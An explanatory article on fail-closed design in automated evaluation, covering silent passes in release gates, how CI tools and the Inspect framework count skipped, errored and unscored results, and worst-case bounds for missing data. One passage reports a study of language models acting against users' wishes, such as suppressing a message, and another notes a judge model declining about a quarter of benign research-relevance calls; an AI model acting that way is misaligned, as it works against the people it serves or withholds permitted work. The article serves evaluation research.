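# Fail-closed design in automated evaluation: when a check that cannot run should count as a failure

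## What failing closed means

When an automated test cannot run, for example because a server is unreachable or a file is missing, a system that *fails closed* counts the test as failed. A system that *fails open* counts it as passed or ignores it. Engineers use the same terms for valves, locks and network equipment. The choice also arises in software that decides whether to release a new program, or whether an AI model is capable or harmless enough to deploy. These decisions often depend on many tests that nobody watches, and some of those tests will eventually break.

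### The parts of an evaluation

A yearly roadworthiness inspection for cars has the same parts as an automated evaluation. The brake test is a *check*, a single test that should end in a verdict of either pass or violation. The gauge that measures the braking force and compares it with the legal minimum is the *grader*, which determines whether a result is good enough. The *harness* is the inspection lane, including the staff who move each car from station to station and write down the readings. The *gate* is the rule that turns all the verdicts into one decision. If no station found a violation, the owner gets a certificate.

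*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an evaluation as an input for an AI system plus grading logic that measures success on the output. In one of its examples, the model has to fix a program that mishandles empty passwords at login. The harness, which is the software that runs the evaluation, gives the model its task and tools, records each step and passes the result on for grading. One grader runs tests to check whether the program now rejects an empty password. Another is a language model that scores the quality of the code against written criteria. Any of these parts can break. The environment may fail to start, the connection to the model may drop, or the grading model may return text that the harness cannot extract a score from.

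### Three outcomes and two boxes

Suppose the rollers used to test brakes at a car inspection have seized, so the inspector can't tell whether a car's brakes work. The honest entry is *unable to determine*, but if the form has only boxes for pass and fail, the inspector has to tick one or leave both empty. If both are empty, whoever adds up the ticks decides how to count the car, quite possibly without noticing that they have made a decision.

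Whether software treats a missing result as a pass or a violation depends on what it counts. A rule that counts violations treats a missing result as a pass, because a check that never ran adds nothing to the count. A rule that requires ten passes out of ten treats the same missing result as a violation. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026), which opens with a release gate that passed on checks it never ran, attributes the problem to the set of available values rather than to the counting. Two values cannot represent three outcomes (pass, violation, and not run), and since normal operation will never produce the third value, somebody has to add it on purpose.

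A check that could not run can be wrongly recorded as a failure as well as a pass. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a system for profiling language models that once recorded 109 work items as FAILED because of a network outage. The system now records such items as INCONCLUSIVE, because an outage is not evidence about the model. For the same reason, it reports an error instead of a zero when it cannot compute a metric.

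Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, found checks that failed open in an AI system that builds small interactive programs on request. Automated checks load each build in a browser and probe it. If a build seemed unsafe to probe, the harness skipped the probe, and the pipeline recorded a pass. Across four runs, this happened to 144 of 895 broken builds and 1 of 972 acceptable ones, where "broken" means that a separate AI judge had failed the build or a user had complained about it. Even a perfect check that needed a live build could therefore catch at most about 84% of the broken ones.

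A gate that blocked every skipped build would have stopped 144 bad builds and one sound one. Xu studied a single deployment, and the four runs may share some builds. Broken builds also made up nearly half of the samples, so ordinary traffic would probably give a milder ratio. Still, the numbers are evidence against assuming that a missing result is neutral. It may well be neutral after a network outage, but if the build itself broke the test, the missing result is strong evidence that the build is bad. A gate usually cannot distinguish these cases, so it needs a default.

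### An old rule about defaults

Computer security adopted a fail-closed default early. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One was "fail-safe defaults", under which a system denies access unless it finds a reason to grant it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let in someone unauthorized, which may never be noticed in normal use.

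Almost the same argument applies to evaluation. If a gate stops a sound release (a *false block*), an annoyed engineer soon investigates, but nobody investigates if the gate lets an unexamined release through.

The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of types of software flaw maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, includes failing open as *CWE-636*. The entry is titled "Not Failing Securely", with "Failing Open" as an alternate name, and cites Saltzer and Schroeder. It covers products whose design causes them to fall back, after an error, to a state less secure than other available states. For example, a network switch normally sends traffic only to the machine that should receive it, but may start sending everything to every machine when its address table overflows. An eavesdropper can cause this by flooding the table.

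MITRE traces the weakness to a wish to "fail functional", which means keeping the product running and support costs down. The designer of a network switch wants the network to stay up, just as the engineer who writes "if the test server is down, log a warning and continue" wants the build to finish. According to the entry, the result is at least a false sense of security among administrators. In an evaluation, that is most of the damage, because all an evaluation produces is someone's belief about the thing under test.

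"Fail-safe" is ambiguous because the safe direction depends on the harm to be avoided. A fire door with an electric lock should unlock when the power fails so that people aren't trapped inside, while a bank vault should stay locked to prevent theft. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* explains fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which must let people inside leave in an emergency but never let people outside come in. "Fail closed" and "fail open" are more specific because they name the direction.

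Most gates exist to stop something, so it is safer for them to fail closed. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, recommends refusal as the default for whatever a gate cannot check. That seems right as a default, but it has exceptions. Blocking an urgent security fix only because a test server is down does harm of its own. *Bounded Loops* also warns that people who write gates document where their gates are too lenient but fail to notice where they are too strict, so the harm from failing closed is easy to underestimate.

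### The silent pass

Ten checks are due before a release, but the database they all read from is down, so none of them runs. The harness returns an empty list of results. The gate finds zero violations in the list and reports success.

This is a *silent pass*, a reported pass where the check did not run or examined nothing. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) uses the label "vacuous pass" and connects it with an older literature on formal properties that hold trivially. The gate's code contains no error in the usual sense. "Every check that ran found no violation" is true when no check ran, because there was no check that could have found one.

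The repair is one more condition:

```
Rule A:   pass if violations = 0
Rule B:   pass if violations = 0 and checks run = checks due
```

The two rules agree whenever everything runs, which is why testing a gate on ordinary days does not expose the difference.

| Checks due | Checks run | Violations | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | pass | pass |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | block | block |
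| 10 | 6 | 0 | pass | block |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | pass | block |

"Checks run" must include only checks that reached a verdict, not those that started and then crashed. The *coverage* of a run is the number of checks that reached a verdict out of the number that should have. Rule B requires both full coverage and a clean record.

Rule B depends on an accurate count of "checks due". Jeon advises computing that count from the definitions of the checks. A hard-coded number becomes wrong as soon as someone adds an eleventh check. Taking the number from the collected results would be worse, since in the example above the rule would compare zero with zero and pass. It would also do this if the definitions file were missing, so a careful version of the rule also requires "checks due" to be greater than zero. Jeon proposes an easy test for any gate, which is to give it a run in which nothing works and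 see whether it blocks.

Gates that don't count results can also pass silently. Some combine the results into a single true-or-false value and block if that value is false. With no results to combine, the program may return a placeholder for "no answer", which is not equal to false, so the gate opens. The fix Jeon describes is to block unless the value is true.

### What to write down

In Jeon's scheme, the third verdict blocks the release but is recorded separately from a violation. Failing closed is a rule about the decision, so it doesn't require anyone to log a violation when a check cannot run. As the 109 work items show, doing so fills the log with faults that nobody observed. A gate can stop a release and truthfully record that it was unable to determine whether the release was sound.

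Counting an undecided result as a pass is the more tempting error, especially when the party being examined controls access. *Operational Identity* (2026) sets out a method for auditing how systems decide that two records are the same. It gives the verdict INDETERMINATE to anything an auditor could not decide, often because of privacy rules, trade secrets or access limits, and holds that this verdict does not support a claim of conformance. If auditors grouped it with PASS, a system that nobody could examine would look the same as one that had passed.

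Many evaluations produce a score and have no gate. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) treats "unknown" as an abstention, excludes it from the pass rate and reports coverage separately. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well online shops serve AI shopping agents, counts a failure of its own scanner as UNKNOWN. It never shows a score without both coverage and worst-case bounds, because a score based only on readable pages would reward merchants for hiding the rest.

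If six of ten equally weighted checks return a verdict and all six pass, the pass rate is 100% and the coverage is 60%. The true pass rate lies between 60% (if the four missing checks would all have found violations) and 100% (if none would have).

Leaving unknowns out of an average is reasonable if the reader sees the coverage beside it. But a gate later built on the average alone can fail open. The rule "Release if the pass rate is above 95%" would approve a run in which only six of ten checks completed and all six passed, even though the evaluation reported the gap in coverage.

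### Checks that ran and got it wrong

Failing closed does not help when a check runs but gives the wrong result. One detector that Xu examined was meant to catch blank screens. It sampled a sparse grid of points and raised an alarm only if all of them had nearly the same colour. On 90 builds that human reviewers had labelled blank, it never raised an alarm. Rule B would have correctly counted the detector as having run, and the blank screens would still have gone out. Such a detector needs a different design, because adjusting the threshold would not have fixed it. It approximated a whole-image measure, and average brightness, a measure of that kind, only weakly separated blank screens from sound ones.

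A grader can also fail good work. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of technical exercises for AI agents, where the tests could require a script at a file path that the instructions never gave, so an agent could write a good script and still fail. Fixing wrong verdicts like these takes a better grader or a clearer task.

In a borderline case, the grader runs to the end without checking anything relevant. For example, a program opens an empty file, compares its zero lines with the reference, finds no mismatch and reports a pass. This belongs with the silent passes, since Hill's definition covers any acceptance where the intended comparison was "absent, bypassed, or semantically unexamined". The equivalent at the inspection lane would be an exhaust probe left hanging in the open air, where the gauge works but measures the air in the garage. Counting completed checks will not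 catch this failure. The harness would also have to record how much each check examined, such as the number of lines it compared, and reject the verdict if the check examined nothing.

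## A release gate that passed on checks it never ran

The release gate in Jeon's paper was part of a system that searches stored sensor readings for defined conditions. Each detector has a specification that names a condition and the detector's expected outcome. A continuous-integration (CI) server, which automatically rebuilds and tests software as developers change it, ran all the specifications. The gate then allowed or blocked the build based on the results.

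On the run that Jeon recorded, the gate reported PASS after 48 seconds. It had run six of its eight consistency checks and neither of its two false-positive checks, which confirm that a detector stays silent when it should. The missing checks did not affect the exit status, the number a program returns when it ends. By convention, zero means success and anything else means failure, and a CI server usually checks only this number. Builds kept passing for about two weeks.

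The only outward sign was that the gate finished early, because the slow checks never ran. Engineers rarely investigate a build that finishes quickly.

### From a missing database to a pass

Jeon traces the false pass through five layers of the pipeline:

1. The setup waited for one database to become ready but had no such wait for another. The pipeline could reach the second database before anything had initialized it, and queries came back with "not found".
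2. The step that loads test data caught the error, printed a warning that infrastructure was unavailable, and continued.
3. Each check that needed the database recorded an empty result and the status "unavailable".
4. The gate collected the checks that had produced a result and counted the violations among them. It never compared the size of that collection with the number of checks that should have been in it.
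5. Another rule in the gate combined the results into one value and blocked only if that value was false, so "no answer" got through.

Jeon thinks no single layer was the defect, since each did what its programmer had intended. That is a little generous to the fourth layer. The third had recorded exactly what happened, so the pipeline still held all the information it needed to block the release. The gate discarded that record and never looked up how many checks were due, which the specifications implied.

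### The two decision rules

In pseudocode, the old gate worked roughly like this:

```
results   = run every case          # null if a case could not run
evaluated = results that are not null

Violation rule:
    violations = number of failures in evaluated
    block if violations > 0

Consistency rule:
    consistent = null                          if evaluated is empty
                 all results in evaluated agree   otherwise
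    block if consistent = false
```

If every case returns null, `evaluated` is empty and neither rule blocks. The null value matters only then. On the recorded run, six consistency checks returned results, so if the rule worked on those six, `consistent` was true. The line that builds `evaluated` was enough to produce the pass, because it removed the two missing checks before either rule ran.

Jeon found the same gap in better-known methods. Thomas Ball and Orna Kupferman, who studied empty passes in software testing in 2008, define a pass as acceptable behaviour on every test in the suite. An empty suite meets that definition. Their model also assumes that every test produces some behaviour, so it doesn't cover a test that crashes first. A data-quality tool used at Amazon measures completeness as the share of filled cells in a column. If a fault deletes half the rows before the tool runs,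 the remaining rows can still score 100%. Both methods evaluate only the input they receive, so someone has to check separately that the input is complete.

### The repair

The repair began by moving the decision into a function that needs no database, so that developers could test it on made-up results. It then added the third verdict, unable to determine, which blocks. For each section of the gate, the rule in CI became approximately this:

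```
expected = number of cases in the definitions
print count(evaluated), "of", expected

block if count(evaluated) < expected    # unable to determine
block if violations > 0
block if consistent is not true
otherwise pass
```

The last blocking line now checks for "not true" instead of "false", so a null blocks. That change alone would not have blocked the recorded run, where six agreeing results gave a true value. Its effect when nothing has run also depends on the programming language. In Python, `all()` returns true for an empty list, so a consistency rule written with it would still pass. The comparison with `expected` covers both cases.

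A strict mode enforces the new requirements. It switches on automatically in CI and stays off on developers' own machines, where the databases are often absent and a strict gate would make offline work impossible. This seems sensible, since no release depends on a laptop run. But if the CI server stopped identifying itself as one, the gate would become lenient again, and only the printed counts would show the change.

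The next build failed with the same six of eight consistency checks that had been enough to pass for two weeks. Builds passed again only after the team closed the gaps in the test environment and all eight checks ran.

Jeon reports eleven regression tests (tests that check whether an old fault has returned) for the repaired function. Six failed on the old code, each because a gate had passed without evaluating any checks. The other five passed even on the old code, so a test suite with only those five would have missed the fault.

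This repair led Jeon to advise trying every gate on a run in which nothing works. A test with a single case missing is also worth having. A developer who tests only the empty run might repair the gate by requiring at least one result, and a run with six results out of eight would then pass again.

Jeon also recommends labelling any count of zero before relying on it. A rule that has never rejected anything may have run and found nothing wrong, may be impossible for any input to trigger, or may never have run.

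### What the repair left open

The repaired gate confirms that the checks ran, but not that the detectors work. The console shows how many conditions the detectors found, but the gate does not use that number. Separate work on the same specifications later found a detector that was firing by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points, and only because of a rounding artifact in an unrelated data snapshot. If it had stopped firing, the console would have shown six of seven conditions detected instead of seven. All eight consistency checks would still have run and agreed, and the gate would have passed the build.

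Blocking the release whenever a condition goes undetected is not an adequate fix, because some specifications exist to confirm that a detector finds nothing. The gate would need to distinguish those specifications from the rest.

Most of the paper's eight other cases concern different mistakes, such as backup files that looked intact but would not load. The faults in Jeon's own tools are closer to the gate's. While anonymizing the paper, Jeon used a script that searched changed files for confidential names before each commit (a saved set of changes). The script counted the names it found, just as the gate had counted violations, so if the only changed file was of a type it skipped, it reported success without searching anything. Jeon had read the code several times without noticing the fault, and found it by running the script.

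A guard against zero files was not enough to fix the script. Its file list left out deleted files, so a commit with four changes appeared as "three of three". The list also left out renamed files, so it was empty from the start for a commit containing only a renamed file, and the new guard did not fire. An expected count is useful only if the fault that drops files from the check cannot also drop them from the count.

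Jeon then found that Git, the version-control program meant to start the script automatically, had never done so in that copy of the project. The script was in place, but nobody had applied the setting that activates it. Until then, the only searches were the ones Jeon had started by hand. A gate cannot detect this failure itself, because its code never runs. Something outside the gate has to check for its report and stop the process if the report is missing.

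### How strong the evidence is

Jeon is the only author, and the system is private and anonymized. Readers can check the paper's measurements of the database only against a snapshot that Jeon made, and they must rely on Jeon's account of the gate. Jeon admits to writing the introduction before extracting the incident from the source documents, and to scaling back three claims in the abstract afterwards. Jeon examined only the two rules that decided the recorded run, so other rules in the same gate may have been sound.

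Jeon does not report how many gates were examined and found to work, and acknowledges that this makes it impossible to estimate how common the fault is. Jeon also does not identify any faulty release that went out during the two weeks, so the practical damage is unknown.

Readers need to take less on trust about the mechanism, because anyone can give the two old rules an empty list and see that they pass. It is also easy to check whether ordinary development tools allow the same thing, because their makers document what happens when tests do not run.

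### How common tools treat skipped and missing tests

GitHub, a site where developers store code and review each other's changes, lets a project require certain checks before anyone can merge a proposed change (a *pull request*). The result of a job in GitHub Actions, its CI service, can serve as a required check. GitHub's *Status checks* currently states, "A job that is skipped will report its status as 'Success'." A skipped job therefore does not prevent a merge, even if the project requires it.

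According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, the outcome depends on what caused the skip. If a path or branch filter skips a whole workflow, its checks stay "Pending" and block the merge. If a condition inside the workflow skips a single job, that job reports success. GitHub also skips a job that depends on a failed job, and the skipped job may not block the merge.

The dependency is the most worrying of these. Suppose a project requires only its "test" job, which depends on a "build" job. If someone proposes code that does not compile, the build fails, GitHub skips the tests, and the pull request may become mergeable without having been tested. This resembles the skipped probes in Xu's study, where most of the builds that the harness could not examine were bad. GitHub recommends adding the condition `always()` to the required job, so that it runs whatever happened before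 it.

GitHub's *Introducing the skipped check run and check suite conclusion* (2020) reserves "skipped" for checks that never started. A check that somebody planned or started and then stopped, perhaps because of a service problem, counts as "cancelled". But the merge rule accepts "skipped" and "neutral" as well as "success", so it ignores the recorded difference between a check that never started and one that passed.

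It is reasonable to let some skipped checks through, since a correction to a help page doesn't need database tests. GitHub gives the example of a required workflow that runs only when files in a `scripts` folder change. A pull request that changes only a file elsewhere never starts the workflow, so GitHub blocks it with the message "Waiting for status to be reported". To avoid this false block, GitHub advises against requiring workflows that can be skipped. But if the workflow isn't required, its failure no longer blocks a pull request that does change `scripts`.

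CircleCI, a separate CI service that reports results to GitHub, had also planned to report skipped jobs as successes. In *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, it announced that it would instead send no report for them, partly to stop skipped jobs from bypassing required checks. The change is now live, according to CircleCI's *GitHub App Integration*. If a project requires a job that is skipped, its pull request should therefore stay pending, because no report arrives.

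Test runners, the programs that find and run tests, mostly fail closed when they find none. pytest, a widely used test runner for Python, exits with code 0 when all tests pass and code 5 when it collects no tests, according to its *Exit codes* documentation. A CI server treats any nonzero code as a failure, so an empty pytest run fails.

Python's own test runner, unittest, used to return success when it ran zero tests. In *Unittest*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, a contributor to the Debian operating system asked for this to change. Debian runs the tests of the software it packages, and many packages were running zero tests because unittest needed the exact location of the test files. If a new version moved those files, a package could go from a full test run to an empty one without any failure. Another participant described a tool that searched old versions of Python for the origin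 of a fault and recorded a success when a version did not yet contain the relevant test.

Python 3.12 made the change, but it also returned an error when all of a file's tests were skipped, which surprised users. One participant argued that finding no tests probably means somebody misconfigured the search, while skipping them all is probably intentional. The developer who wrote the change agreed. Python's *unittest* documentation now reserves exit code 5 for runs in which no tests "were run or skipped".

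The argument is convincing for a Windows test on a Linux machine, but not for Jeon's database. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail* presents skipping as a way of "keeping the test suite green", and one of its examples is a test that needs a database that is currently unavailable. If Jeon's false-positive checks had been pytest tests written that way, both would have been skipped and the suite would have stayed green. pytest counts skipped tests separately, but it hides the details by default.

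In version 9.0.0, Gradle, a build tool used mainly for Java, began to catch one cause of unrun tests but introduced another. Its test task now fails if test files exist and no filter applies but the task discovers no tests, as happens when a project configures the wrong test framework. The same release removed an old convention that automatically supplied extra test tasks with their tests. According to the upgrade guide, projects that relied on it "will silently stop executing tests", and their builds do not fail.

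| Tool | What happened | Default result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | A filter skipped the whole workflow | "Pending", merge blocked | closed |
| GitHub | A condition skipped one job | "Success" | open |
| GitHub | A job was skipped after an earlier job failed | May not block the merge | open |
| CircleCI | A job was skipped | No report to GitHub | closed, if the job is required |
| pytest | No tests collected | Exit code 5 | closed |
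| pytest | Tests skipped | Suite stays green | open |
| unittest | No tests run or skipped | Exit code 5 | closed |
| Gradle 9 | Test files present, no tests discovered | Error | closed |
| Gradle 9 | Extra test task with no tests configured | Task skipped, build continues | open |

Apart from CircleCI's, these defaults mostly fail closed on an empty run and open on a skip. But "skipped" covers both a test that nobody needed and a test that could not run, and the person who writes the test chooses the label. In unittest, a setup step might open a database connection for a group of tests. If the connection fails and the setup code raises an exception, the tests do not run. The runner reports an error for an ordinary exception and a skip for the special `SkipTest` exception.

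A project can override the default. PyPI's *pytest-error-for-skips* describes an add-on that turns every skipped test into a failure, for teams that want CI to run everything. The add-on would also fail the Windows test on the Linux machine. If a suite contains deliberate skips, a narrower rule similar to Jeon's strict mode fits better. Under such a rule, a missing database causes a skip on a laptop and an error in CI.

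## How an evaluation framework counts samples that errored

A test that cannot run either blocks a software build or lets it through. Most AI evaluations produce a score, and a test item that breaks can also change that score. Leaving the item out of the average gives a higher score than counting it as wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, publishes an open-source evaluation framework called Inspect. Inspect calls a test item a *sample* and a grader a *scorer*, and its documentation explains how each kind of failure affects the score.

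### Verdict, error or unscored

According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a scorer has three main ways to record what happened on a sample:

- It can return a verdict on the model's answer, which enters the average.
- It can raise an error, for example because the task has no usable reference answer. Inspect stores the error, and the sample gets no score from that scorer.
- It can return "unscored" if it ran to the end without reaching a verdict. This happens when a second language model does the grading and its reply contains no grade that the scorer can extract. Inspect stores the value NaN ("not a number") and leaves the sample out of the average.

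The policy gives an example with four samples, in a run that continues after an error:

| Sample | What the scorer did | Value | In the average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returned "correct" | 1 | yes |
| 2 | Returned "incorrect" | 0 | yes |
| 3 | Raised an error | none | no |
| 4 | Returned "unscored" | NaN | no |

The accuracy is 1/2, because Inspect averages only samples 1 and 2. Suppose sample 3 had hit an error earlier, while the model was still working on the task. If the `score_on_error` setting is off, Inspect leaves the sample out of the average and the accuracy is still 1/2. If it is on, Inspect scores whatever the model had produced before the error, and the accuracy is 1/3 if that partial work is incorrect.

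Inspect's text-matching scorers mark an answer incorrect if the model under test ignores the required format, but if a grader model's verdict is unreadable, Inspect leaves the sample unscored. This is reasonable because following a format is often part of the task, while a grader's mistake is not evidence about the model under test.

The drawback of counting unreadable replies as errors is that one score mixes skill at the task with skill at formatting answers. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), in which language models sort documents into sixteen categories, scores replies this way. Mistral 7B gave unreadable replies on 2,771 of 38,377 documents, and gpt-oss-20b on only 9. Mistral's accuracy rose by about three points when the study left such documents out, so formatting accounted for some of its measured errors.

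### What a run does after an error

By default, an Inspect run stops at the first errored sample. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes the settings that control this:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `fail_on_error` | Stops the run at the first error unless changed. A value of 0.1 tolerates errors in up to 10% of samples, 5 tolerates five errors, and `False` tolerates any number. |
| `retry_on_error` | Reruns an errored sample up to a chosen number of times before counting it as failed. |
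| `score_on_error` | Scores the partial work on an errored sample. The run continues to the end, but the error still counts towards the `fail_on_error` limit when Inspect sets the final status. |
| `fail_on_refusal` | Records a model's refusal to answer as an error. Without it, Inspect scores whatever the model produced. |

The default fails closed. A run that stopped early keeps its completed samples but has the status "error", so nobody should mistake it for a finished evaluation. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide for people who write tests with Inspect, recommends that test code also let errors stop the run unless there is a clear reason to handle them, because "failing fast is better than silently running broken code". A scorer that caught its own exception and returned "incorrect" would hide the fault from every setting in the table.

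This default does not cover unscored samples, because an unscored result does not count as an error. It neither stops the run nor triggers a retry. If the grader model returned nonsense on a third of the samples, the run could still finish normally and report accuracy on the other two thirds. Inspect therefore fails open when a grader model gives no usable verdict, although it fails closed when something crashes.

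A reader who sees only the accuracy cannot tell whether any samples were left out of it. Inspect records `scored_samples` and `unscored_samples` with each score, but the two numbers do not always add up to the size of the test. Errored samples appear only in the individual sample records, and a sample is not counted as unscored if its scorer returns nothing.

Repeating a sample can also hide a missing score. If Inspect runs a sample twice and gets one correct answer and one unscored result, by default it averages only the correct answer and counts the sample as scored. It is safer to divide `scored_samples` by the number of samples in the dataset, for the same reason that Jeon took the number of expected checks from the checks' definitions. The individual repetitions also need checking.

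An operator can also close an incomplete run by hand. If the Inspect process dies while some samples are hanging, a recovery option marks those samples as errors and can give the log the status "success". After a provider outage, this could close a run in which most samples never finished. UK AISI therefore offers an optional limit, `--incomplete-max`, above which manual recovery does not proceed.

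### One run, three scores

Suppose an evaluation has 200 samples and a release requires an accuracy of at least 65%. The model gets 120 right and 60 wrong, and the other 20 error. With `fail_on_error=0.1`, Inspect allows up to 20 errors, so the run finishes.

| Treatment of the 20 errors | Calculation | Accuracy | Decision at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 120 / 180 | 66.7% | pass |
| Count them as wrong | 120 / 200 | 60.0% | block |
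| Count them as right | 140 / 200 | 70.0% | pass |

The model's answers are the same in every row, so the release depends only on how errors are counted. The bar requires 130 correct answers, so the model would have needed to get at least 10 of the 20 samples that errored right. Leaving those samples out amounts to assuming that it would have got about 13 of them right, the same two-thirds rate as on the rest.

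The figures of 60% and 70% are *worst-case bounds*, the lowest and highest scores that any outcome on the missing samples could produce. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach to missing data from about 1990. For an accuracy, the calculation is simple:

```
lower bound = correct / all
upper bound = (correct + missing) / all
width       = missing / all
```

The bounds require no assumption about why the samples failed, but they can be wide, and a larger test does not narrow them if the same share of samples is missing. They also don't account for the sampling error from testing on a limited number of items.

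A gate can use the bounds to choose among the three verdicts:

```
pass                  if lower bound >= bar
violation             if upper bound < bar
unable to determine   otherwise
```

In the example the bar lies between the bounds, so the result is "unable to determine", and a gate that fails closed would block the release until someone reran the 20 samples. (The two bounds swap roles in a test where a high score means danger.)

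How a framework counts missing answers may hardly matter when there are few of them. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a study of how language models reason about preferences, reports accuracy bounds for 8,640 tasks with 185 missing answers. Accuracy was 83.46% with the missing answers counted as wrong, 85.60% with them counted as right, and 85.29% with them left out.

But in the same data, leaving out incomplete results also produced an impossible score. The study put the tasks into groups of six and counted a group as correct only if all six answers were correct. The bounds for this measure are 34.86% and 36.53%, but leaving out the 144 groups with a missing answer gives 38.73%, which is more than the model could have scored even if every missing answer had been right. The score is too high because 120 of those groups already contained a wrong answer, so leaving them out removed known failures.

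Researchers can use worst-case values to test a conclusion as well as a score. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how language models update probabilities, replaces each missing value with the one least favourable to its conclusion and repeats the analysis. It describes a result as holding in the worst case only if the conclusion is unchanged.

### When leaving errors out is safe

Let *m* be the share of samples that are missing, *p* the model's success rate on the samples with a verdict, and *q* the rate it would have had on the missing ones. The true rate is (1 − *m*)*p* + *mq*, so leaving out the missing samples overstates it by *m*(*p* − *q*), which is zero when *p* = *q*. If the model in the 200-sample example would have failed all 20 missing samples, the overstatement is 0.1 × 66.7%, or about 6.7 percentage points.

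Leaving out samples that errored is therefore safe only if the errors are unrelated to the outcome. The skipped probes in Xu's study did not meet this condition, because nearly all of them were on broken builds.

UK AISI had to judge this for its own data. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied what made language models more likely to act against their users' wishes, for example by suppressing a message. They used Inspect to collect more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in simulated work situations. About 6% of the samples errored, and another 1% errored at first but succeeded on an automatic retry.

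The researchers considered how these failures could bias their results. A particular action by a model might crash the environment. Long transcripts might also fail more often because they involve more calls to the model, and their length might be related to the behaviour under study.

Järviniemi and colleagues then scanned the recorded error messages. Over 95% of the errors came from external infrastructure, such as a failed attempt to fetch the key for accessing a model. The errors also clustered in time. Every new run would fail for a brief period, and later the failures stopped completely. They concluded that most failures probably happened before the model had produced any output, so its behaviour could not have caused them.

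This is much better evidence than simply stating that the errors were random, although the researchers inferred the timing of the failures from the pattern. If less than 5% of the errors had other causes, only about 0.3% of all samples remain in doubt. Worst-case bounds would have helped little here, because with 6% of samples missing they would be about six points wide, and in four of the eleven environments the unwanted behaviour appeared in only 5% or 6% of samples.

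Retrying errored samples, unlike leaving them out, can give complete coverage, but UK AISI warns that it can still shift the results. If a bug occurs only on certain inputs, the model gets extra attempts at those inputs and may do better on them.

Suppose an agent solves a task in half of its attempts, gives a wrong answer in a quarter, and crashes the environment in the remaining quarter. Counting crashes as failures gives a score of 50%. Leaving them out gives about 67%. Rerunning every crashed sample until it finishes also gives about 67%, but the report then shows every sample as scored. UK AISI advises checking whether retried samples have significantly different results from the others. Inspect keeps the original errors in each sample's record, so an evaluator can identify the retried samples.

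Missing results are sometimes clearly related to the experiment. *AMEL* (2026) tests whether earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's yes-or-no judgments. About 7% of its 84,088 responses were unreadable, and the share differed between experimental conditions by more than chance would explain. It also ranged from 0.05% to 28.4% across models. Under the least favorable assumptions about the missing answers, the main effect kept its direction, but its size became uncertain.

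The choice made less difference in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which analysed 52,500 judgments by seven models, 94.2% of them readable. The paper computed the error rate three ways, counting unreadable judgments as positive, counting them as negative, and leaving them out. The rate changed by less than two percentage points for five models and by no more than about six for the other two. But 23% of the smallest model's ratings were unreadable, so the overall figure of 94.2% would mislead anyone choosing that model.

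### When the judge refuses

A grader model, or *judge*, can also refuse to give a verdict. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured whether 25 judges give the same verdict when the wording of the instruction changes. In one task, the judge had to pick the more relevant of two passages from a collection of COVID-19 research. Given identical prompts, one judge, a Claude Sonnet model, declined about a quarter of the calls, while most of the others declined none.

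A judge is most likely to decline sensitive material, so an evaluator who leaves these refusals out gets a score for the less sensitive part of the collection. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists both safety refusals and rate limits as causes of data "missing completely at random". That is plausible for rate limits, which depend on traffic, but safety refusals are unlikely to be random because they normally depend on what the prompt contains.

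JudgeSense has its own harness, which separates refusals from malformed replies. If the harness cannot read a judge's completed reply, it counts the reply as a disagreement between the two wordings. If the judge refuses, the harness removes that pair from the main score and reports the refusal rate separately. Bellibatlu and colleagues rejected treating refusal as another answer because a judge that refused everything would then appear perfectly consistent. They also report a stricter figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement.

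| What happened | Inspect by default | JudgeSense |
|---|---|---|
| The model under test gave a malformed answer | Text-matching scorers count it as wrong | Counts as disagreement |
| The model under test refused | Scores whatever the model produced | Left out, with the refusal rate reported |
| A separate grader model gave an unreadable verdict | Left out as unscored | Does not arise, since the judge is the model under test |
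| Too few results arrived | Stops on an error, but not on unscored samples | Withholds the main result below 100 items |

The researchers ran out of credit while testing two judges on another task, leaving 17 usable items for one and 80 for the other. Both counts were below the minimum of 100, so the harness gave no main result for either judge. Inspect has a comparable limit for errors, but its documentation describes none for unscored samples, so an evaluator who wants one must check the counts separately.

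The two harnesses differ most in how they count refusals, and the right choice depends on the purpose of the evaluation. When the purpose is to decide whether to use a judge on medical texts, its refusals should count as failures, because it will refuse in real use too. But a refusal contains no judgment, so it is little help in measuring how consistently the judge decides. Reporting the refusal rate beside the score serves both purposes.

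A harness first has to recognize refusals, which model providers label differently. Anthropic's interface gives "refusal" as the stop reason, while interfaces that follow OpenAI's format give "content_filter". According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, a harness that checked for only one of these labels would report no refusals for models that use the other and would count their refusals as disagreements.

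### Blaming the model for a broken tool

Errors that a harness records are easier to handle than faults that look like wrong answers. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes several such faults. The study tested coding agents on 112 real software bugs from 84 projects. One case study, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, found an undocumented behaviour that led to unintended timeouts. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, a hidden background check made commands stall, which looked like poor performance by the model.

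Large C and C++ projects can cause the same confusion even when the agent is not at fault, because they may take so long to build that time runs out before the agent can test its repair. Le and colleagues warn that the resulting failures in both situations are "indistinguishable from real model failures".

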